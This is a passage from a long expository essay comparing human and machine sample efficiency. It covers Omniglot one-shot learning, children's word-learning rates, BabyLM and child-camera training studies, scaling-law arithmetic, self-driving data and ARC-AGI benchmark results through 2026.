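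| Learner | After practice on 30 alphabets | After practice on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People (who had only their own earlier experience) | at most 4.5% | |
| Lake's stroke-based program | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| Polis and Ilin's network | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same, with rotated characters added | 1.75% | 4.9% |

The human error rate is an upper limit, because people answered quickly and earned nothing extra for being right. The prototypical network uses the averaging method described above, but its developers train it on thousands of small practice problems that resemble the test. This approach, called meta-learning, trains a network to learn new categories well. Polis and Ilin's network compares the two images part by part, and after practice on 30 alphabets it made fewer errors than people.

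The second column is the fairer comparison, since most people can read only one or a few alphabets. With five alphabets, the stroke-based program hardly got worse, while Polis and Ilin's network made more than eight times as many errors as before. Turning each character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and treating the results as new characters removed most of that increase. This gives the network four times as many categories without any new handwriting, but it was chosen by engineers who know what kind of practice helps. Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score with 30 alphabets when their network matches all 20 test characters at once and uses each answer only once. That score can't be compared with people's scores, because people answered one question at a time.

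Lake and colleagues also set tasks other than recognising characters. People who have seen a new letter once can draw new examples of it or invent other letters in the same style. When judges tried to tell the stroke-based program's new examples from people's, they identified the machine's correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. As of 2019, no other single program had attempted all the tasks.

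Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, built a system that recognises and draws characters without first training on other alphabets. It covers the ink of one character with a few soft-edged blobs, fills them with extra dots to make a thicker prototype, and measures how well other characters overlap with this prototype. Human judges mostly could not tell its drawings from people's, but it recognised characters less accurately than the best networks. Zou and Kurtz acknowledge that the system starts with some built-in knowledge, because it assumes that a character consists of a few stroke-like parts.

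Extensive general experience does not guarantee good results on Omniglot characters. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed two general-purpose models pairs of these characters and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. GPT-5.2 got 75.6% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9%, where guessing would give 50%. On similar questions about photographs of animals and objects, they scored 99.5% and 92.7%. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognising familiar things rather than comparing shapes. That is plausible, but familiarity cannot be the only factor, because GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on printed English letters (74.3%) than on Omniglot's mostly rare scripts. Newer models may do better.

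### Why children learn words faster and faster

A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank measured this change in 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had filled in a standard checklist of the words their child said, at least three times for each child.

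Frank's model compares each word to a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears it. In the simplest version every drop is the same size, so a child who has heard twice as much has twice the odds of saying any given word. The accelerating version lets the drops grow as the child gets older:

odds of saying a word ∝ age^κ

The exponent κ is 1 if the drops stay the same size and greater than 1 if they grow. Suppose a 20-month-old has a 25% chance of saying "spoon", which is odds of one to three. At 22 months the child is 10% older. With κ = 1, the odds rise by 10% and the chance becomes 27%. With κ = 12, the odds rise by a factor of 1.1^12, or about 3.1, and the chance becomes 51%.

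Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five groups of children, and the model estimated that κ was above 1 for 99.5% of children. When Frank fixed κ at 1, the model predicted that children would not say some common early words until age 21. Hearing more speech does not seem to explain why learning speeds up, because recordings from four other projects showed no clear increase with age in the number of words children hear per hour.

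For comparison, Frank trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from scratch on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Because these models don't produce words spontaneously, he measured how well they predicted each word in context and converted the result to the same scale. Their exponents clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across separate models trained on 0.5 to 24 million words. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the models' remaining reducible error, whereas the children's rate of improvement kept rising. When Frank calculated the children's exponents the same way as the models', they were still far above 1.

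Children use words they know to work out new ones. A child who knows "cup" and hears "pass me the whisk", with only a cup and a whisk on the table, can guess which object is the whisk. But children's memory and processing speed also improve as their brains mature, and a language model has no equivalent of this maturation. The formula uses age, so its exponent of 12 reflects all of these causes of faster learning, not earlier word learning alone.

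Parents' reports also complicate the estimate because they record what a child says, which depends partly on being able to pronounce it. A child who has understood "spoon" for months may therefore seem to learn it suddenly. The checklists are well tested as a measure of early language, but Frank notes that the evidence is a statistical fit rather than an experiment, and that most children had too few reports to estimate their individual acceleration reliably. Small errors in the reports can't explain the difference between about 12 and about 1, but it is unknown how much of that difference comes from learning to learn.

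### Learning from examples in the input

Larger language models can learn from little new data, more like the preschooler with the ibex. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, when its input included a grammar and other reference materials. It did about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. This is called in-context learning. Meta's speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR, released in 2025, uses it for speech. Given a few recordings with transcripts in a language missing from its training data, it can transcribe more speech in that language, though less accurately than in the languages it trained on.

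Such abilities depend on a lot of earlier learning. Frank notes that in-context learning typically appears only after a model has trained on vastly more language than a child hears, though meta-learning may produce fast word learning in other ways. A person who learns Kalamang from a book also draws on a lifetime of language, but this is far less than the model was trained on.

In-context learning also does not store what the model has learned. The model's weights stay the same, so when the user starts a new conversation without the grammar, the model is no better at Kalamang than before. By contrast, a face recognition system keeps its new embedding in a database, and a child who picks up "ibex" at the zoo may still know the word a year later. A developer can save the materials and add them to every new input, but the model then has to process them again each time. Further training does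 change the model's weights, but it can take far more examples, such as the 50 hours of Kinyarwanda recordings described earlier.

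## What gap remains when the comparison is made fairer

Large language models and people start a new task with very different amounts of earlier experience. A fairer comparison is to train a model from random weights on roughly the data a child gets, and test what it has learned. Researchers have now done this for language and vision.

### Language models with a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in its smaller track. The larger limit is a generous estimate of what a 13-year-old has heard. The organisers' website, BabyLM (2026), compares this with Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 times as many.

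BabyLM entrants may go through their training data at most ten times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), who ran the previous round, explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that extra passes had kept improving scores, but no child hears every sentence dozens or hundreds of times. The rules still let entrants spend more computation on each pass, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

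*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports scores for models trained on 100 million words under the 2026 rules. Its best model learns how to split words into parts as it trains, instead of using a fixed list of parts.

| Test | Guessing | Standard GPT-2 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| Properties of things | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
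| Tracking what is in which box | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

The grammar test consists of sentence pairs such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks", and the model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Individual people agree with the answer key on about 89% of these pairs, around ten points more than the models. On the other tests, the models are barely better than guessing.

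A model trained only on text might be expected to do badly here, since a child learns about boxes by putting things into them. Adding pictures has not solved the problem so far. In 2024 no entry trained on text and images beat the organisers' own models, and in 2025 the entries that beat them came from the 10-million-word track and a track that allowed feedback from a larger model. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the design of the image track may be part of the reason. The most popular idea in 2025 was to order the training text from easy to hard, but changes to the network's design or its training objective worked better.

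The organisers also hoped to test models by putting examples in the input, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from them. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for this appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about ten times as much language as an adult has heard or read, by the estimates given earlier, yet adults routinely learn from a few examples.

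### One family's conversations

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small GPT-2 models on speech recorded in 20 English-speaking homes, where children aged 6 to 36 months wore cameras. Models trained on one family's speech, a mean of 142,000 tokens, averaged 55% on a simple grammar test. The model for the family with the most speech (726,000 tokens) scored 58%, and a model trained on all 20 families together (2.8 million) scored 67%. Scores for world knowledge and the properties of things stayed between 50 and 51% throughout, no better than guessing.

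These models were trained on far less language than the children heard. At the monthly rates given earlier, a child hears 726,000 words in somewhere between three weeks and seven months. The flat scores therefore show that a text-only model learns little about the world from this much home conversation, but not whether it would learn more from several years' worth.

The models' scores also depended on where the words came from. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families scored several points apart, and models improved faster when trained on conversations written by GPT-4, which are probably more varied than talk at home. However, those conversations draw on what GPT-4 learned from a much larger training set.

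### Grammar that children seem to learn from almost no examples

Linguists have long argued that children must be born with some knowledge of how grammar works, because they master some rules despite hardly ever hearing a sentence that demonstrates them. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested this argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* by training language models on 10 to 100 million words of transcribed speech, subtitles and simple texts. They also made versions of the sets of up to 50 million words without any sentences that directly demonstrate the rules.

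They tested several rules, including these three:

- Binding: "the boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "the boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- Question formation: "the dog that can swim will come" becomes "will the dog that can swim come?", not "can the dog that swim will come?"
- Islands: we can ask "what did Ana eat before she read the letter?" but not "what did Ana eat soup before she read?"

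The table shows the transformers' scores; guessing would give 50%. The direct examples are missing from the 10- and 50-million-word sets but not from the largest one. The children's scores come from earlier studies.

| Rule | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 58% (age 4) | 89% (age 6) |
| Question formation | 56% | 54% | 52% | 38% (ages 3 to 4) | 80% (ages 4 to 5) |
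| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 55 to 67% (age 3) | 78 to 93% (ages 4 to 5) |

When trained on 10 million words with no direct examples, the models already scored above chance on every rule, though only barely on binding. Restoring the examples made no consistent difference. A learner can therefore pick up part of these rules from related sentences without any inherited grammar, which weakens the linguists' argument.

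But the children learned more from less data, having heard perhaps 10 to 50 million words by age five. Yang and colleagues describe the models as levelling off at about 75% on binding, but the scores were still rising at 100 million words, so it is hard to tell from these models alone whether they level off. The original GPT-2 is better evidence. It has the same design and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, roughly seven billion words, but scored only 77.5%.

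The gap is clearest in question formation. Models trained on up to 100 million words scored just above chance, while the original GPT-2 scored 79%, about the same as the older children. If those children had heard 50 million words, a network of this kind needs between two and 140 times as much to match them. This estimate is very rough, because web text differs from speech and the tests differed too. The children acted out sentences or produced their own, while the models only compared two written versions, so Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages directly.

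They also tried building in assumptions that might help. One version of the model was first trained on sequences of nested symbols, another was guided by diagrams of sentence structure, and a third initially gave more weight to recent words, to imitate a young child's short memory. These changes improved scores on general grammar tests but did not consistently help with the rules above. If people start with an assumption that helps them learn these rules, it is not simply one of these three.

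### What a network can learn from a child's camera

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one child, and on transcripts of what people said. That is about six days of waking life. The network learned to give similar embeddings to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment. When tested on which of four frames showed a named object, such as a ball, it was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing.

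*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) extended the work to about 500 hours of video from three children. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for a child whose parents often talked to each other about things out of view. The results show that the method doesn't depend on one unusual child, but they are not an independent replication, since Vong led both studies.

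Training on 3.5 times as much video of the first child raised the score on the original test only slightly, to 63.2%. The test itself may be the reason, since CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, scored only 66.7% on it. Some frames labelled "floor" or "hand" are probably too ambiguous for anyone. No children took the test, and the networks could go through their data up to 100 times.

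The strongest results so far concern skills that need no words. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) used 868 hours of video from 34 young children, or about three months of waking time. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the missing patches. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network uses the few patches from the second mainly to work out how things have moved.

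The researchers then used the trained network to perform tasks it had not been trained on. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shifted one small patch of the cup and had the network predict the next frame. They took whatever moved with the patch to be part of the cup. The network followed motion nearly as well as specialised systems trained on labelled data, and separated objects about as well as several of them. It also judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, though it used a second camera view that some competing systems lacked. Training on 132 hours of video from a single child worked nearly as well, even when the network went through the video only once and in roughly the order it was recorded.

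Aw and colleagues got much worse results when they used the same videos but hid equal shares of both frames. V-JEPA2, another leading method, also did much worse on the physical reasoning test after training on the children's videos than after training on its usual data. So for motion and depth, a better learning method can remove much of the apparent need for data.

The network still had help that a baby may not have, because the researchers designed the procedure for reading each answer out of it. They suggest that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain. They compared the network with other machines, not children, and it learned no words or categories.

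### Children and a network on the same new categories

Qiu and Leong (2026) compared children with a convolutional network in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*. The 24 children, aged five to seven, saw six pairs of invented objects for six seconds each and heard the category named in one, three or all six pairs. They then had to find the category's members among 12 new objects. The network trained on the same pairs. The table shows the scores for the easier version, in which the objects in a pair differed in few other respects.

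| What defined the category | Children, 1 label | Network, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |

Children needed only one label to learn shape and pattern categories, while the network needed several and still did worse. But when the objects in a pair also varied in other ways, the network got every size category right, while the children scored between 48 and 62% however many labels they had. Children have learned that shape usually matters for an object's name and that size often doesn't, which helped them with shape categories and hindered them with size categories.

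The network and the children were tested under slightly different conditions. When a pair had no name, the network was still told whether the two objects belonged together, but the children were not. The children's score counted how many of the six members they picked, while the network's counted correct decisions about all the images. Neither difference explains why the ranking changes between shape and size.

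### Whether a larger model would close the gap

The human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each one counts as a weight, the brain is larger than any known language model. Larger models need less data to reach a given performance, so size could partly explain why people learn from so little data.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the models behind Chinchilla:

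L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that more weights or data can't remove. The other two terms are the loss from having too few weights and the loss from having too little data.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, a developer can't gain by adding 1% more weights and using 1% less data. The 1% increase in weights cuts the size term by about a% of its value, and the loss of data raises the data term by about b% of its value, so the two must balance:

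a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the total reducible loss is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An infinitely large model has no size term. To end up with the same loss from a smaller amount of data, D', it needs

B/D'^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

which gives a saving of

D/D' = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The table uses Hoffmann's original constants and those from a 2024 correction by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. The last row is for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers often train small models on far more data than the best split would give them, because small models are cheaper to run.

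| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.34 and 0.28 | 0.348 and 0.366 |
| Data saved, starting from the best split | 8.5 times | 7 times |
| Data saved, starting from 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens | 55 times | 165 times |

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel rounds the first of these results to a factor of ten and compares it with a gap of thousands to millions. He takes this as a sign that people are on a different learning curve. If a language model trains on 50,000 times as many words as a person encounters, as estimated earlier, cutting its data by a factor of 8.5 would still leave it with about 6,000 times as many. Cutting it by a factor of 165 would leave about 300 times as many.

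The calculation is right, but it applies to one kind of model trained in one way. Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to transformers with up to about 16 billion weights, trained mostly on text the models had not seen before. A different design or training method could change the formula's constants, which matter more than Patel allows. If a and b were both 0.1, an infinitely large model would need 1,024 times less data. The formula also assumes that the data term is the same for models of every size, which nobody can check for a model as large as a brain.

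Equal loss is also a poor measure of equal ability. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, and their trillions of training tokens cover law, medicine and dozens of languages, a range no single person knows. The factor of 50,000 therefore doesn't measure how much more data a model needs to match a child. Based on the figures above, the factor for the grammar of questions seems to be at most a few hundred.

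### Methods that use more computation and less data

Developers have had little reason to save data while new text was plentiful, so there may still be easy ways to get by with less. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes several. The simplest is to train on the same text more than once. Up to about four passes, this works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text.

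With many more passes over the same data, a network starts to memorise its examples. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford dealt with this by penalising large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called an ensemble. They estimated that with 200 million tokens, close to the number of words a person encounters by adulthood, very large models and ensembles could do as well as the standard method would with about five times the data.

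A model can also produce some of its own training material. In one method, developers find pairs of related documents in a collection, train a model to write one from the other, and add its output to the training set. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. In another method, before training on any text, the model is trained to predict grids of cells that change by simple rules, with a different rule to work out each time. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text.

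The largest reductions in training data come from programs that learn to predict the results of their own actions and then practise on those predictions. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, does this for Atari video games. Before each move, it simulates possible moves using its learned model of the game. It also re-analyses old play using what it has learned since. After about two hours of play on each of 26 games, it beat the human tester's score on 15. The tester had also practised each game for about two hours.

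| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The AI does best in fast games that give points constantly. In Private Eye, a detective game, points are rare and the player has to explore. People know what clues and buildings are for, and the earlier experiments with disguised games suggest that this knowledge saves them a lot of time.

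Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, doubts that such programs are relevant to the comparison with people. In a comment on the essay, he discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games and had simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. He argues that people who replay a memory stop paying attention to their surroundings, so imagined practice replaces real experience instead of adding to it. This seems right for conscious daydreaming. Brains also replay recent events during sleep, often faster than they happened, but nobody knows how much learning this adds.

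It is unclear whether the latest frontier models learn more from each example than earlier ones did. A lower loss would not show that they do, because larger models, more computation or a different mix of training data could also reduce it. Only a comparison of old and new methods on the same data could separate these causes. Patel suspects that recent progress has come mostly from broader and better data. He points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and argues that rivals can copy data through a public service much more easily than they can copy training tricks.

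### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. According to the essay, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have supervised its driving software for 10 billion miles. At an average of 25 miles an hour, Waymo's total is 8 million hours, or 400,000 times the teenager's practice, and Tesla's is 400 million hours, or 20 million times the teenager's practice.

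Much of this ratio comes from ignoring the teenager's earlier life. Patel counts all 16 years of it and still estimates a gap of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. Tesla's cars have had about 4,300 times as much experience, which fits his estimate, but Waymo's have had only about 86 times as much. Miles driven are also a poor measure of training data, because finished systems drove many of them and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The two learners also reach different levels of skill, since new teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, and Waymo reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

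According to the essay, most of the remaining gap has ordinary causes, above all the size of the network in the car. A recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion four-bit weights. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. The scaling formula supports part of this argument, because a network that is too small needs much more data and has some error that no amount of data removes. However, the formula was fitted to text, and much of the brain does things other than driving.

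Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with everything a self-driving system has been trained on. But he claims that no known general learning program could drive like a person after 30 hours of lessons, even if it had first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. If such a program existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they actually did.

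The essay's author replies that such a program might be too large for a car's computer and might need more computation than anyone has been willing to pay for. Byrnes had already rejected both explanations in his comment. The author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is far more driving than a teenager needs but less than a teenager's total experience. Nobody has run either experiment, so the driving example can't settle whether an important algorithm is missing.

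Experiments that train models on child-sized amounts of data test the essay's explanation more directly. The video network of Aw and colleagues supports the essay, because it combines familiar components and learns about motion and depth from a few months of a child's visual experience. The language results support Byrnes's view, since years of competition have not produced a model that learns meaning or the harder rules of grammar from as many words as a child hears. But these models were also small and mostly trained on text alone, so they do not rule out the essay's explanation.

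Patel makes another argument that cannot be answered by pointing to people's earlier experience. Even after pretraining, developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single skill, such as polishing a document, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, and an educated adult does not need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. The essay notes that a large model can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. Pretrained models can therefore learn some things quickly, but what they learn from their input does not change their weights. Patel's evidence also shows how much data companies buy when it is worth the price, which may be more than the models need.

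In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) focus mainly on the lack of lasting learning. They write that AI models learn essentially nothing once they are in use, because engineers choose the data, the goals and the order of training for them. A child does all of this alone, switching between watching, trying things out and asking. They propose a system that would learn both by observing and by acting, with a controller that decides when to do each. Most of its parts already exist as separate methods, much as the essay claims, but nobody yet knows how to build the controller at scale.

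## What narrow parity and sample efficiency say about general capability

People often draw three general conclusions from results like these, all of which rest on assumptions that hold fairly well for humans but much less well for machines. Some take a machine's success at one human task as a step towards general ability. Some define intelligence as efficient learning, which would make sample efficiency the main thing to measure. Others argue that a system that needs so much data must be limited in what it can do.

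### From one task to general ability

We can reasonably infer that a chess champion could do other difficult things, because they improved by concentrating, remembering and learning from defeats, which are all useful elsewhere. A face matcher becomes accurate through training that adjusts every weight for one purpose, which engineers chose. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence of what engineers can do, but not of what else the system can do. For example, getting better at matching border photographs will not enable it to transcribe a spoken sentence.

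Face recognition would be a poor test of general ability even in people, because skill at it is only weakly related to intelligence test scores.

Parity supports a broader claim only if the test is broader. The test needs varied conditions, because a test on audiobooks alone could not have revealed how badly the audiobook-trained recogniser did on other recordings. It also needs new kinds of case, not just new examples of familiar kinds. For instance, a tester might keep all children's speech out of the training data and then test the system on children. Ideally the developers don't know which kinds will be tested, because otherwise they can prepare the system for them and the score partly reflects their foresight.

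People and machines should also face the same limits on time, tools, information and practice. In many of the earlier comparisons they did not. The forensic examiners had two months, which favoured people, while the speech recognisers had trained on the same kind of telephone call used in the test, which favoured machines.

Even a test that meets all these conditions supports a claim only about as broad as the test. A face matcher that worked on masked faces, twins, babies and images from heat-sensing cameras would show general ability with faces, but it would still be narrow AI.

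### Performance and competence

A person or machine may know more than a test shows. Linguists call what someone does performance and the knowledge behind it competence. A toddler who calls a fish a "fis" may protest when an adult says "fis", because the child knows the right sound but can't yet produce it. In 2020 Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that researchers comparing people and machines often mistake a difference in performance for one in competence. He recommended testing both under similar constraints, for example by making people choose from the same fixed list of labels as a network.

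Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, applied this idea to adversarial speech, which is sound designed to fool a speech recogniser. In the version they studied, software strips a spoken command of the sound features that the recogniser doesn't use. The recogniser can still transcribe the command, but people hear what seems to be noise. When the inventors of the method asked people to write down the words, nobody could, so the inventors concluded that people could not understand the commands.

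Lepori and Firestone made new clips with the same method and gave easier tasks to 500 people in five experiments. In one, participants heard each clip forwards and backwards and chose the version that contained English. Both versions have the same length, loudness and mix of frequencies, so participants had to rely on the patterns of speech. In other experiments, participants supplied the last word of a phrase such as "it is no use crying over spilled", or solved a simple sum. In all five experiments, people who could not easily transcribe the clips still picked up some of the speech.

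Human listeners therefore appear to hear badly degraded speech rather than only noise. They still don't equal the recogniser, since it could transcribe clips that people could not, and familiar phrases make guessing easier. But someone worried about hidden commands to a phone may only need to notice that a noise contains speech.

Sensitive tests can also reveal unexpected information in a face matcher. Researchers have recovered a person's sex and head angle from embeddings trained only to represent identity. This information is still about faces, so finding it does not show that a face matcher is a general system.

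### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a different way of measuring intelligence in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task, either by programming in the right rules or by supplying enough training data. Skill alone therefore reveals little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has met before. His formula is long, but a simplified version for a single task is

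efficiency = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors and experience are both measured as amounts of information relevant to the task. The difficulty of generalising reflects how much of the solution the learner can't take directly from its training examples. A system's intelligence is its average efficiency over many tasks.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task. The first starts with 50 units of relevant information and gains 10 from experience, while the second starts with 10 and gains 30. The first is more sample-efficient because it needed only a third as much experience. Chollet's measure ranks the second higher because it reached the same skill from 40 units in total instead of 60. The measure controls for both priors and experience because a designer could otherwise score well by building in the answer or by training the system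 on millions of similar cases.

Nobody can calculate the full measure, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that solves each task, and no general method can find that length. It also depends on how much relevant information a person inherits, which is unknown even for faces. Chollet therefore designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help.

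According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5%, using networks that trained further during the test. The foundation, which now runs these tests, then released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about 300 seconds each instead of 30.

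The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner scored 91.25%. The winning system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions, so has to discover the rules and the goal. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

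The test measures how many actions a system needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level,

level score = (person's actions ÷ system's actions)²

Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. A system can earn a little extra on a level by using fewer actions than the person, but its score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, as in this invented game:

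| Level | Person's actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 |

The system completed four of the five levels, but its weighted average is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 15, or about 32%. A system that matched people on the easy first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 0.5%, so models were not completing the first level efficiently.

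Scores have risen quickly since then. The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
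| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan.

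The two columns of scores show how a model's performance can understate its competence. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's settings also preserve its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the provider's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Human players can remember their reasoning between moves, so the higher scores seem the fairer comparison.

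However, extra software can also contribute knowledge the model lacks. With software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects software built for the test.

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by people, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person might well fail some of them. The target number of actions for each level comes from a middle-ranked player among those who finished that level, so people who got stuck do not affect it.

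The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) notes that only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. GPT-6 Astra's standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while people can finish most games in a few minutes.

The test also leaves out most of what Chollet's formula would count as experience. It starts counting at the first move, so it ignores the trillions of words a model has trained on and the years a person has lived. Developers could also train a model on many similar games. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their standard numbering of colours without being told what the numbers meant. To make this harder, the foundation keeps 110 of the games private and makes them unlike the public ones. The scores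 are therefore good evidence that a trained model can learn some unfamiliar tasks with as little new experience as people need, but not that its original training was efficient.

### Whether the puzzles favour human vision

A language model may receive a grid as a list of numbers, row by row, rather than as the picture people see. In a grid 64 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are then 64 places apart in the list. The model therefore has to infer that scattered numbers form a moving block, which people spot at once. The rules of the games also suit people because the designers based them on assumptions about objects, gravity and purposeful movement that humans share from early childhood.

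Critics therefore argue that the tests partly measure how closely a system's priors resemble ours. People's slow progress in the disguised video game described earlier supports this argument. Researchers could test it by rearranging the cells of every ARC-AGI-3 grid in the same random way. People would probably be lost, while a system with no assumptions about space would do exactly as well as before.

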